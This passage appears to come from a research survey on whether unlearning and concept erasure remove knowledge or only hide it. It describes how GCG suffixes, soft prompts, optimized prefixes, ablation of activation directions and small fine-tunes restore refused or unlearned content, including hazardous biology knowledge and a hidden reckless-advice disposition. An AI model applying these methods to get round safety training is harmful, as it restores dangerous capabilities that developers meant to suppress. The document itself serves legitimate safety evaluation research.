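As in UnlearnDiffAtk, each position $i$ of the prompt holds a list of weights over the vocabulary, here with all the weight on the current token $a$. The gradient of the loss with respect to this list has one number $g_{i,v}$ for each vocabulary entry $v$. Moving the weight from $a$ to $v$ should then change the loss by about

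$$\Delta L \approx g_{i,v} - g_{i,a}.$$

One backward pass through the model gives this estimate for every possible swap at every position. The estimate can be badly wrong, because the gradient describes tiny changes and swapping a token is a large change. So GCG, like the search of Jones and colleagues, uses the estimate only to make a shortlist, which in GCG is the $k$ most promising tokens for each position. It then picks a random batch of swaps from the shortlist, runs the model on each to get the exact loss, keeps the prompt with the lowest loss and repeats the process from that prompt.

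Here is one step with invented numbers. The model reads "Name a drink:" followed by two words that the search may change, and the target is "tea". Only five words are available. The search starts from "blue stone", where the loss is 3.0, so the model gives "tea" a probability of $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. The gradient yields these estimated changes in the loss:

| Position | blue | stone | cup | leaf | rain |
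|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (now "blue") | 0 | +0.3 | −1.3 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| 2 (now "stone") | +0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | −1.5 | −0.3 |

With $k = 2$, the shortlist is "cup" and "leaf" for both positions. That makes four candidates, few enough to run them all:

| Candidate | Estimated loss | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|
| cup stone | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| leaf stone | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| blue leaf | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| blue cup | 2.2 | 1.9 |

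The search keeps "blue cup", which the gradient had ranked last of the four, and the probability of "tea" rises to about 15%.

AutoPrompt makes the same estimate but chooses one position in advance and tries swaps only there. If it had chosen the first position, it could have done no better than "cup stone". This small difference has a large effect in practice. With the same number of model runs per step, Zou and colleagues got the open chat model Vicuna to produce an exact target string in 88% of cases with GCG and 25% with AutoPrompt. The method of Wen and colleagues, which rounds to real tokens at every step, never produced the target string.

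For refusals, the target is the opening of a compliant reply that also repeats the request, because a prompt could produce a bare "Sure" by changing the subject. The search adds its tokens after the request, and it can sum the losses across many requests and several models to find one suffix that works for all of them. Suffixes found on small open models also worked on commercial models of 2023, with success rates of up to 84% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. These results show that the disposition to refuse was a thin layer over abilities the models were already known to have. They don't show what happens when developers try to remove the abilities themselves.

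### Embedding-space search on unlearned models

Schwinn and colleagues used soft prompts to study that question in unlearned models. Against refusal training, their search took much less computation than GCG, needing nine steps on average to trigger an affirmative reply to a given request. They then tested a version of Meta's Llama 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. They wrote 55 questions with short answers and, for each question, a target text that began an answer without revealing it.

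The original Llama 2 answered 34.5% of the questions correctly, and the unlearned model answered 3.6%. The best soft prompt, a single free embedding shared by all the questions, raised the unlearned model's rate to 30.9%. An embedding fitted on a quarter of the questions still reached 28.6% on the rest, so it was not storing answers to particular questions. Using 20 free embeddings instead of one lowered the best rate to 25.5%, whereas the extra embeddings should have raised it if the search were putting answers into the prompt.

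The comparison with the original model unfairly favors the attack, though. Schwinn and colleagues counted a question as answered if the right answer appeared in any reply collected during the attack, including text decoded from the model's intermediate layers, while the original model had one try at each question. They also tested a baseline without any search. Sampling 100 replies per question from the unlearned model, with the randomness turned up, produced the right answer for 27.8% of the questions. So the knowledge was certainly not hard to reach, and a patient user would have obtained most of it by asking repeatedly. Similarly, in the erased image models, random tokens had much of the effect of optimized ones.

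A second test used a benchmark of invented facts, which a model could learn only from the researchers' fine-tuning. They taught Llama 2 the facts, then used two standard methods to make it unlearn 1% of them. After unlearning, its answers scored 0.28 and 0.26 for word overlap with the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Soft prompts raised the scores to 0.53 and 0.54, and to 0.52 on questions left out of the search for those prompts. Some of that overlap may come from phrases that any fluent answer would share, and there is no score for a model that never saw the facts for comparison.

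### RMU and the search that first failed

These were early unlearning methods, and a stronger one soon seemed to work. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for removing that knowledge, called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). The biology part of the test, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 four-option questions, so guessing earns 25%. RMU cut the score of Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, from 64.4% to 29.9%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

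RMU works on activations. Let $M_\theta(t)$ be the model's activation at a chosen layer when it reads token $t$, and $M_{\text{ref}}(t)$ the same activation in the original model. RMU picks a random vector $u$ once, scales it by a constant $c$, and minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{hazardous}}\,\big\lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,u \big\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}\,\big\lVert M_\theta(t) - M_{\text{ref}}(t) \big\rVert_2^2 .$$

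The first term pushes the activations toward the same meaningless vector whenever the text is about a hazardous topic. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps them as they were on all other text. In the Zephyr model, RMU changes weights only in layers 5, 6 and 7 of 32. Once these layers react to a hazardous phrase, they distort the activations for the rest of the prompt, and the model usually produces gibberish. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), which builds on RMU, criticizes the perturbation for ignoring which features of the text carry the hazardous knowledge. A more basic problem for deletion is that nothing in the loss requires the model to lose a fact, and the later layers keep their original weights.

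Li and colleagues reported that RMU withstood GCG and probes meant to read the knowledge from internal representations, but not fine-tuning on the hazardous texts. One could take the GCG search's failure as evidence that the knowledge was gone.

Łucki and colleagues showed that the fault lay with the search. GCG normally adds its tokens after the request. A language model reads from left to right, so by the time it reaches the suffix it has already processed the hazardous question, and RMU's noise is already in the activations. They therefore put the optimized string in front of the question, to stop the model from recognizing the topic in the first place. They also changed the loss. Alongside the probability of a target text, the new search compares the unlearned model with the original one, layer by layer, while both read the same prefix $p$ and question $q$:

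$$L_{\text{rep}} = \frac{1}{n\,|S|} \sum_{l \in S} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lVert h^{\text{unlearned}}_l(t_i \mid p, q) - h^{\text{original}}_l(t_i \mid p, q) \big\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $h_l(t_i)$ is the activation at layer $l$ for token $t_i$, and $S$ is the set of layers compared. For RMU, these are the three layers it modifies. Early tokens are weighted up to twice as heavily as late ones, because noise that enters early disrupts everything after it. As in Prompting4Debugging, the original model guides the search.

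Researchers fitted a prefix of at least 100 tokens on six WMDP questions that the original model had answered correctly and the unlearned one had not. With the prefix, the RMU model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose from 29.9% to 53.9%, or about 300 more correct answers. A prefix fitted on six questions could not have supplied that many answers, and the weights never changed, so most of the recovered knowledge must have been in the model all along. The result mattered to the debate on unlearning because RMU, the best-defended method of the time, had withstood an earlier, weaker gradient search.

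### The other routes back

Łucki and colleagues ran the same tests on two other models made from Zephyr. One was trained with negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that makes correct answers to hazardous questions less likely than they were in the original model. The other was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) to refuse questions on the same topics. This refusal training was not meant to remove anything, so the DPO model gives an idea of what suppression looks like in these tests.

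| WMDP-Bio accuracy | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery attempt | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Answer read from the best intermediate layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Optimized prefix | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Critical weights removed | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Activation directions removed | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuned on 10 unrelated examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

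To remove activation directions, they ran hazardous questions through the original and the unlearned model, and took the difference between the average activations at each layer. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction $\hat r_l$. While the unlearned model answers, they subtract from every activation whatever part of it lies along that direction:

$$h_l \leftarrow h_l - (h_l \cdot \hat r_l)\,\hat r_l .$$

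This restored RMU's score completely, to 64.7%, even when done only at layers 5 to 7. One vector per layer is too small to hold the answers to 1,273 questions. These vectors came from comparing the unlearned model with its knowledgeable original. When the researchers instead estimated the directions from the unlearned model alone, by contrasting hazardous questions with general-knowledge ones, RMU still reached 54.6%.

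The ten fine-tuning examples came from a set of biology texts that unlearning was supposed to leave unaffected. That set was built to exclude the hazardous topics. After training on the ten examples, the RMU model regained most of its score, with little change in its general knowledge. Ten texts on other subjects can't teach a model the content of WMDP-Bio, but they seem to switch off the reaction to hazardous phrases. With 1,000 such examples, all three models regained their full scores.

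Reading the answer from intermediate layers gave the opposite result. This method, known as the logit lens, converts activations partway through the model into token probabilities as if they came from the last layer. In the original Zephyr, it finds the right answers from about layer 19. In the RMU model, even the best layer gave only 31.8%, barely more than the model's final output. The other rows of the table show that the knowledge was not deleted, though this result alone would suggest it was. RMU's noise enters at layer 5 and stops the later layers from computing the answer, so the lens has nothing to read even though the weights that would compute it are still in place. The model trained to refuse with DPO computes the answer and then outputs a refusal, so the lens picks up much more.

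On these numbers, RMU seems to differ only superficially from refusal training. Every intervention that restored knowledge in the DPO model restored at least as much in the RMU model. The case of NPO is less clear. Four of the five attempts recovered less from the NPO model than from either of the others, which Łucki and colleagues interpret as a sign of deeper unlearning. NPO also lowered the model's score on the general-knowledge test by six points, but damage alone does not explain the difference, since DPO lowered it by more than eight and was easier to reverse.

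Another experiment helps show what a tester without the weights would have seen. Instead of adding a prefix, the researchers made small typographical changes to the questions. Changes at regular intervals, which required no information from inside the model, hardly affected RMU's score, although blind disturbance had worked quite well on erased image models. When the researchers used the activations to find the words that triggered the unlearning direction and changed only those words, the RMU model scored within 2.2 points of the original model on the same altered questions.

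The multiple-choice score overstates what an attacker would gain, because it counts whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability as the model's answer, even if the model would go on to write nonsense. The best prefixes restored the score but did not always restore normal conversation. With some prefixes that did restore conversation, the model gave confident answers that were often wrong. The scores show that the knowledge remained, but not that an attacker would get a usable assistant for hazardous biology. RMU was not the only fragile method, as Che and colleagues found weaknesses of varying degree in eight removal methods using a benchmark of eleven attacks.

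### Models that read text and images

*POPS* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to models that take images as well as text. The models had learned profiles of invented people, each with a portrait and details such as occupation and birthplace, and had then unlearned some of this knowledge. The method, Prompt-Optimized Parameter Shaking, first searches for a suffix and then fine-tunes the model.

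In the first stage, the searcher trains a copy of the unlearned model on a set of stand-in profiles, then makes the copy unlearn them. The searcher looks for a suffix that brings the stand-ins back, and only then applies it to the people the original model was meant to forget. The search doesn't use those people's details, so the suffix can't contain them. In the second stage, the searcher collects the model's answers under the suffix and fine-tunes the model on them, which strengthens any traces of the forgotten details in those answers.

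The headline result is a recovery of 82%, and it needs some unpacking. These are the figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model, after unlearning by gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the forgotten profiles:

| Score | Before unlearning | After | With suffix | Suffix and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten people, multiple choice | 43.5% | 40.2% | 42.5% | 42.9% |
| Forgotten people, fill in the blank | 25.7% | 14.5% | 17.7% | 18.2% |
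| Retained people, multiple choice | 46.4% | 41.5% | 43.5% | 43.5% |

The 82% refers to the first row, where unlearning had removed only 3.3 points. The suffix alone recovered 70% of that loss, and ordinary GCG recovered 48%. On the fill-in-the-blank questions, where guessing is harder and unlearning had lowered scores much more, the full method recovered only about a third of the loss.

The last row raises another doubt, because the suffix helped almost as much with people the model was supposed to remember as with those it was supposed to forget. Gradient ascent had made the model worse at answering in general, and the suffix may have repaired some of that damage rather than reached hidden facts. In one run with a milder unlearning method, the attacked model scored 46.9% on the forgotten people, above the 42.0% it had scored before unlearning, so at least part of that gain can't be recovery.

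Li and colleagues also tried stronger unlearning, with a second pass of gradient ascent. Accuracy on the forgotten people fell to 32.2%, and the attack recovered nothing. But accuracy on the retained people fell to 26.9%, close to chance, so the model was useless for this task. They conclude that no setting they tried both kept the model useful and resisted the attack. This fits the view that unlearning hides knowledge, but it is much weaker evidence than the RMU experiments.

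### A disposition hidden on purpose

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, November 2026) describes a case in which the researchers knew the suppressed behavior was still there because they had hidden it themselves. The behavior was a disposition to give reckless advice on extreme sports or personal finance.

Africa and Holmes start from inoculation prompting, a technique that Anthropic has used in training some of its Claude models. Developers sometimes want to train on data that contains something useful along with a bad habit. They put an instruction such as "You give dangerous extreme sports advice." before each bad example, and the model learns to tie the habit to the instruction. Without the instruction, the model mostly doesn't show the habit. The weakness is that any user can type the instruction. Africa and Holmes replaced it with a neologism, a newly invented token.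 They first trained the token's embedding to stand for the habit while the model's weights stayed frozen, then fine-tuned the model with the token in place of the English sentence, and finally deleted the token from the vocabulary. When they put the token back, the reckless advice returned.

They tried this on three open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters: Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and the Allen Institute's OLMo. On sports and finance, none of 21 hand-written prompts raised the average danger score, which runs from 0 to 1, more than 0.02 above that of the model before any fine-tuning. Then they gave the attacker the weights and used GCG to search for a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, of 20 typeable tokens. GCG maximized the log-probability of the start of a reckless answer minus that of a safe answer to the same request. It ran for 250 steps,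 testing 64 token swaps at each. They ran the search on three versions of each model for each topic: the model before fine-tuning, one inoculated with the English sentence, and one inoculated with the deleted token. Each version then answered 50 new requests, four times each, under all three of the resulting prompts.

The table gives the share of answers that were both dangerous and believable, under whichever prompt worked best on that version.

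| Model and topic | Before fine-tuning | English sentence | Deleted token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, sports | 4.5% | 78% | 70.5% |
| Gemma, finance | 11% | 60.5% | 52.5% |
| OLMo, sports | 15.5% | 75% | 41.5% |
| OLMo, finance | 8% | 50% | 24.5% |
| Qwen, sports | 15% | 21.5% | 4% |
| Qwen, finance | 3.5% | 69% | 5.5% |

On Gemma, the trait came back almost as far as if there had been no secret token, and on OLMo about half as far. The first column shows what the same search gets from a model that never learned the habit from these data, so it serves roughly the same purpose as the retrained model in the definition of deletion. Few studies of recovery include this comparison.

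The comparison depends heavily on how the answers are scored. By the danger score alone, Gemma before fine-tuning reached 0.94 on sports under its worst prompt, higher than the 0.75 of the version with the deleted token. All the prompts GCG found mixed gibberish with requests for wrong or misleading advice, and the original model complied with advice too absurd for anyone to follow. The fine-tuned models wrote short, plausible, reckless tips in the style of their training data. Africa and Holmes added the believability test only after seeing the search results, so the size of the difference should be treated with some caution. A second AI judge agreed with 85% of the believability ratings it checked.

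A further comparison supports their reading by showing that the search does not produce believable reckless advice from just any fine-tuned model. A method called GRAFT sends the updates from harmful examples into a separate set of weights during training and deletes those weights afterwards. Under the same kind of search, at most 2.5% of the GRAFT models' answers were dangerous and believable. For Gemma, the low rate may partly reflect damage, because the GRAFT models there were less coherent. On OLMo, they were coherent in at least 96% of answers and kept more of the useful content than the token method did. Yet on sports, only 2% of their answers under the search were dangerous and believable, compared with 41.5% for the model with the deleted token.

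The search found prompts that ask for bad advice in words the fine-tuned model responds to, but it did not rediscover the secret token. Under these prompts, the models' activations stayed far from the state that the token produces. On Gemma, prompts found on the version with the English sentence also worked on the version with the deleted token, in 44% of answers on sports and 41% on finance, so an attacker would not need the weights of the model under attack. The gradient was not always necessary either. By the stricter score, one hand-written description of a reckless coach raised Gemma's rate on sports by 37 percentage points over the untouched model.

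On Qwen, the search found no input that brought back the suppressed behavior in the version with the deleted token. For sports, this may be weak evidence, since the search barely changed the version with the English sentence either. For finance, the same search brought the version with the English sentence to 69% and the version with the deleted token to only 5.5%, even though the reckless habit was still in the weights.

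## The case that a search can create what it appears to find

Every recovery described so far has a rival explanation: the search may have written the missing content into the input. Let $R$ be the event that a search brings the behavior back. What an auditor learns from $R$ depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(R \mid \text{material remains})}{P(R \mid \text{material deleted})}.$$

If the search succeeds as often on a model without the material as on a model with it, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a successful recovery is no evidence of whether the model contains the material.

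Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, argue that soft prompts can elicit answers a model never learned. They asked versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 about invented authors. The original models had no training data on these authors, other versions had been fine-tuned on facts about them, and further versions had then unlearned those facts by one of seven methods. For each question, the researchers added soft-prompt vectors and optimized them until the model produced the target answer, doubling the number of vectors whenever the search failed. On Llama 2, the search needed an average of 3.07 vectors for the original model, 2.95 for the fine-tuned one and between 3.06 and 3.40 for the unlearned ones. None of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers then removed the questions and used random strings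 as targets, which almost certainly appear in no training set. One vector made the model output 150 characters, and ten vectors made it output more than 400.

These searches targeted the answer itself, so the optimizer could write it into the vectors. Schwinn and colleagues had targeted only the opening of an answer and tested their soft prompt on questions they had left out of the search. The result therefore discredits audits that supply the forgotten text, but not all audits with soft prompts. It also doesn't show that the seven methods deleted anything, because the number of vectors can't distinguish a model that contains information about the authors from one that doesn't.

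### How much an input can hold

Take a model with embeddings of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, roughly the dimensions of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, and give the search 20 positions. At 16 bits per number, the two kinds of prompt can hold

$$\text{soft: } 20 \times 4{,}096 \times 16 \approx 1.3 \text{ million bits} \qquad\qquad \text{typed: } 20 \times \log_2 128{,}000 \approx 340 \text{ bits}.$$

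An answer key for WMDP-Bio's 1,273 four-option questions needs two bits per question, or $1{,}273 \times 2 = 2{,}546$ bits. The soft prompt has room for the whole key about 500 times over, while the typed prompt has room for 170 answers, or 13% of the key.

The figure for the soft prompt is a ceiling, since a model can't read out every bit, but measured capacities are also large. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) reports that a single trained vector made Llama-3.1-8B reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of text. The model's ability to predict language helps it reproduce ordinary text, but one vector could also make it produce nearly 800 random tokens. Even at four bits per token, that is more information than the answer key contains. Chen and colleagues used random strings drawn from 94 characters, about 6.55 bits each, so the 400 characters from ten vectors come to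 about 2,600 bits, slightly more than the key.

For typed prompts, the bound is less protective than it looks. If 20 typed tokens took a model from guessing to a perfect score, most of the answers would have to come from somewhere other than the prompt. A middling score needs much less information. Łucki and colleagues used at least 100 typed tokens to raise the RMU model to 53.9%, and 100 tokens from this vocabulary can hold about 1,700 bits. A prompt that stored the answers to 490 questions and left the model to guess the rest would reach the same score with 980 bits. A code that spreads its errors over all the questions can do better still. To get a share $a$ of $n$ four-option answers right, it needs at least

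$$n\left[\,2 + a \log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2 \frac{1-a}{3}\,\right]$$

bits, which comes to only about 350 for this score. Size alone therefore can't rule out that the prefix carried answers. The argument that it didn't has to rest on the fact that the search used only six questions.

The calculation also covers only content stored in the input, but an input can hold an instruction instead. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) distinguishes an embedding that must encode a whole arbitrary text from one that carries a task instruction. An instruction can be very short if the model can already carry it out. The three tokens that UnlearnDiffAtk adds to a prompt hold about 47 bits, given Stable Diffusion's vocabulary of about 49,000. That is far too little to store a picture but may be enough to describe one. A generator that had never been trained on images of garbage trucks might still produce an image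 that a classifier labels as one if the prompt led it to draw a large green lorry with a hopper at the back.

### False recoveries from an untrained network

Xiang and colleagues' search for starting noise gives the optimizer even more freedom. The table shows how often a classifier recognized the target in their control runs on a network with random weights, where every recovery is false. The runs used 50 target pictures of each kind.

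| Version of the search | Van Gogh's style | Taylor Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Running the generator backwards | 48% | 86% |
| With an optimizer correcting the errors | 60% | 88% |
| Also starting from a partly noised picture | 28% | 60% |
| Also penalizing low energy (TINA+) | 0% | 0% |

Correcting the errors, which was meant to make the search more accurate, made false recoveries more common.

The penalty in the last row works as follows. A genuinely noised picture at step $t$ is a mixture of the encoded picture $z_0$ and random noise $\epsilon$,

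$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 toward 0 as the noise takes over. The energy of an array is the sum of its squared numbers. Noise contributes 1 per number on average, and the cross term between picture and noise averages to zero, so an array of $D$ numbers should have the energy

$$m_t = \bar\alpha_t \lVert z_0 \rVert_2^2 + (1 - \bar\alpha_t)\, D .$$

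An encoded picture has less energy than pure noise, so the energy ought to rise on the way back to noise. In the untrained network it fell. TINA+ expresses the gap in standard deviations, with $v_t$ as the variance of the energy, and adds a penalty to the loss:

$$r_t = \frac{\lVert z_t \rVert_2^2 - m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}, \qquad\qquad \text{penalty} = \max(0,\; -r_t - 10)^2 .$$

The penalty applies only to a route whose energy is more than ten standard deviations too low. With this correction, the search still brought back Van Gogh's style in 46% of cases on a model treated with STEREO, an erasure method designed to withstand prompt searches. Five searches through the text prompt recovered it in 0% of cases.

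The control is less convincing than its zeros make it seem. A network with random weights lacks the concept, but it also can't process images at all. A better comparison would be a working generator trained on everything except Van Gogh. It might well reproduce his paintings from suitable noise, since people use the same backward technique to edit real photographs. The penalty restrains only the array's total energy at each step, so the array can still encode the target. The success rates also vary little between erasure methods. For churches, they range from 78% to 94% across eight methods, while those of UnlearnDiffAtk range from 4% to 98%. One would expect this if no method alters the visual knowledge, as Xiang and colleagues believe, but also if the search can rebuild almost any picture on a working generator.

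### A recovery that had to succeed

The erasure method AdvUnlearn changes only the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into vectors for the image network. *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Beerens, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) points out that a search over these vectors bypasses the encoder and leaves the original Stable Diffusion, so vectors that revive the concept are "guaranteed to exist". The search brought back Van Gogh's style in 92% to 93% of cases. This confirms that the image network is intact, which was already clear from AdvUnlearn's design. On ESD, which does change the image network, the same search reached 99.8%.

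RECORD, a search for typed prompts, has to go through the altered encoder, so it does test the erasure. With 64 tokens, it raised the rate for Van Gogh's style on AdvUnlearn from 0.8% to 33%.

Beerens and colleagues also ran searches over the encoder's vectors from many random starting points. Near every one, they found vectors that produced Van Gogh's style, and they saw no clear difference between the original Stable Diffusion and the erased models. They take this as a sign that erased models are vulnerable almost everywhere. It also makes finding one such set of vectors unsurprising, and the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained without Van Gogh would have them too.

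### Running the search on things the model never learned

The natural control is to search for something that was missing from training. Pham and colleagues did this twice with Textual Inversion, the technique behind their own search. In one experiment, they looked for four film characters in Stable Diffusion's training data. They found many images of Sonic and Miles Morales, few if any of Gwen Stacy, and none of Spider-Man 2099, who appeared in a film released after the dataset. The words that Textual Inversion learned worked much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099 than for the other two. In the other experiment, they trained two diffusion models from scratch on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and left all the zeros out of one training set. The search for a zero worked worse on the model trained without them.

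The digit experiment applies the retraining standard on a small scale, and it is evidence against the idea that a learned word can produce anything at all. But Pham and colleagues show only sample pictures and give no success rates, and "worse" results don't rule out some successes. Their search recovered erased objects from ESD in about 60% of pictures. We would need the rate for a Stable Diffusion model trained without those objects to know how much of that to credit to the model rather than the search.

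*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements for a narrower kind of content, images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 has memorized and reproduces almost exactly when given their captions. Two methods, NeMo and Wanda, are meant to prevent this copying by pruning (disabling) the weights that seem responsible. The search, DoRI, starts from the vectors for the original caption and adjusts them to lower the noise-prediction loss on the memorized image. An image counts as recovered if at least one of ten generated pictures passes a threshold for copying.

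| Images | Caption alone | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized, pruned with NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Memorized, pruned with Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Not memorized | 0% | 0% |

The last row is the control, a comparison that most studies of erased images lack. The search raised the pictures' average similarity to the non-memorized targets from 0.17 to 0.48, which is still below the 0.7 threshold for copying.

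However, the control works only because Kowalczuk and colleagues stop the search after 50 steps. With more than 500 steps, they could make the model reproduce arbitrary images, memorized or not. They also tried restricting the vectors, but this did not prevent false recoveries. The evidence is therefore how quickly an image returns. They chose the 50-step limit after seeing that an unlimited search gives false results. That would be a concern if memorized images returned only slightly faster than others, but 73% of the images pruned with NeMo came back after a single step.

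The search can also fail on a model that still works well. After the researchers fine-tuned all of the model's weights against vectors that DoRI had found, another 50-step search recovered only 2% of the memorized images, and general image quality did not decline. This is a favorable case because the model had been trained to resist the same kind of search. All these results concern individual pictures. A style or a type of object is harder to test because a generator may be able to assemble it from parts.

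### Keeping the answers away from the search

For facts, there is a control that doesn't need a second model. The researcher splits the forgotten facts into a set $T$ that the attack may use and a set $V$ that it never sees, and scores only $V$. Let $A$ be the answers to $V$, $\theta$ the unlearned weights, and $Y$ whatever the attacked model outputs. The attack works only with $\theta$, $T$ and some random choices, so $Y$ can't reveal more about $A$ than $\theta$ and $T$ do together:

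$$I(Y; A) \;\le\; I(\theta, T; A) \;=\; I(T; A) + I(\theta; A \mid T).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. If $T$ contains no information about $A$, the first term on the right is zero, so everything the attack recovers about $V$ came from the weights, regardless of the prompt's capacity.

This protects both the prefix fitted on six WMDP questions and the soft prompt that brought back Harry Potter facts on questions left out of the search. It can fail in two ways. First, the search may pick up something from $T$ that helps on $V$, such as a preference for the longest option in a multiple-choice test. Second, some searches, including the one against RMU, use the original model as a guide, which adds information that the inequality doesn't include. With six questions the added information should be tiny, because the search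 uses the original model's activations only on those six.

Deeb and Roger (2024) built a test on such a split in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They count a fact as removed only if the final weights carry no information about it. For example, if unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the final weights should be the same as if it had been founded in 1949, apart from the randomness of training. Their attack fine-tunes the unlearned model on $T$. The inequality covers this attack too, even though the attack changes the weights.

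They tested three unlearning methods, including RMU, mainly on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. Each run used 628 facts for fine-tuning and 157 others for the test. The facts came from three sources: the years of major events in the 20th century, subjects from a general-knowledge test with little overlap between them, and a filtered version of WMDP. They had to filter WMDP because some of its questions draw on the same information and others test skills. They unlearned the facts as plain text but fine-tuned and tested with multiple-choice questions, so the result didn't depend on one format. Their measure is

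$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after fine-tuning on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after fine-tuning on } T}.$$

For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. This rate somewhat overstates the attack's success because it includes correct guesses. Suppose the original model scored 80% and the unlearned one 70.4%. The recovery rate would be 88%. But guessing alone would score 25%, and if we subtract that from both scores, the unlearned model has 45.4 of the original's 55 points, or 83%. In this example, a model with no knowledge left would still have a recovery rate of 31%.

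To check that $T$ doesn't give away $V$, Deeb and Roger invented random birth years for random names. A model that had never learned any of them reached at most 31.2% on $V$ after training on $T$. They also taught a model these birth years by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate was below 35%, close to guessing, with two of the three unlearning methods, but it was still high with RMU. The test can therefore give low recovery rates as well as high ones, which makes the 88% more informative. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from a short round of fine-tuning is stored more superficially and is easier to reverse.

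A low rate is harder to interpret, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on some facts might not release the others. In one experiment, the researchers taught birthdays to the first half of a model's layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the information was still in the model. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, and fine-tuning on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. The attack worked against this form of hiding, but a method designed to defeat it might hide facts more successfully.

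### Sorting the recoveries

The table ranks the recoveries from best protected against this objection to least. Whether the weights stay fixed is a poor guide to that ranking. Deeb and Roger change the weights but still have the strongest case, because they control what information is available to the attack. The search for starting noise leaves the weights unchanged but allows the target picture to enter through the input.

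| Recovery | Control | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, by fine-tuning on other facts (Deeb and Roger) | Independent test facts; a model that never learned them stays near chance | How much of the 88% is guessing |
| Hazardous biology with a six-question prefix; Harry Potter facts with a shared soft prompt | Test questions kept out of the search | Gains from test-taking habits |
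| Memorized images after pruning (Kowalczuk and colleagues) | Same search on images not memorized | Whether a slower recovery means anything |
| Reckless advice after deletion of a secret token (Africa and Holmes) | Same search on the model before fine-tuning | Effect of a scoring rule added after the search |
| Erased objects and styles with a learned word (Pham and colleagues) | Concepts rare or absent in training | Size of the difference |
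| Erased images with typed prompts (Zhang and colleagues; Chin and colleagues) | Too few bits for a picture; some runs with random tokens | Whether a description is enough |
| Erased images from optimized noise (Xiang and colleagues) | Untrained network | What a generator trained without the concept would do |
| Concepts erased by AdvUnlearn, with vectors that bypass the text encoder (Beerens and colleagues) | None needed: the image network is unchanged | Whether any text can reach the concept |
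| Exact answers with soft prompts aimed at them (Chen and colleagues) | Models that never learned the answers do equally well | Whether anything remained |

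## The case that some training removes more than it hides

In some models with an erased concept, searches find almost no inputs that bring it back. But a low success rate is as hard to interpret as a high one. The concept may be gone, but the model may also be too damaged to draw anything well, or the search may be weak, as the first GCG attempt on RMU was. Evidence for removal therefore has to come from models that resist several kinds of search and still perform well otherwise.

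### Avoidance and removal in image models

Lu and colleagues point out that image generators draw a coherent picture even when given a meaningless string such as "asdf hjasfk". So when an erased model is prompted for a church and produces a pleasant landscape, the landscape doesn't show that the model can no longer draw churches. They propose two mechanisms that could produce it. In guidance-based avoidance, training changes where the prompt steers the model, but the model can still draw the concept if something else steers it there. In destruction-based removal, training makes the concept's images themselves unlikely. In the notation used for ESD, avoidance lowers $P_\theta(x \mid c)$ only for prompts $c$ close to the concept's name, while removal lowers $P_\theta(x \mid c')$ for every prompt $c'$.

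They tested seven erasure methods on ten kinds of object and three artists' styles. Besides UCE and both versions of ESD, these included:

- RECE, which edits weights by formula and repeatedly removes embeddings that would regenerate the concept
- STEREO, which searches for adversarial prompts and then fine-tunes the model against them
- task vectors, which fine-tune a copy of the model to draw the concept more often and then move the original weights the opposite way
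- gradient ascent, which reverses the sign of the ordinary training loss on 500 pictures of the concept, for at most 60 steps

The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognized the concept. Textual Inversion produced the learned word from 100 images in 3,000 steps. For the two columns on unfinished pictures, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model ran the rest.

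| Erasure method | Name alone | Learned word | UnlearnDiffAtk | Finishing after 5 steps | Finishing after 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
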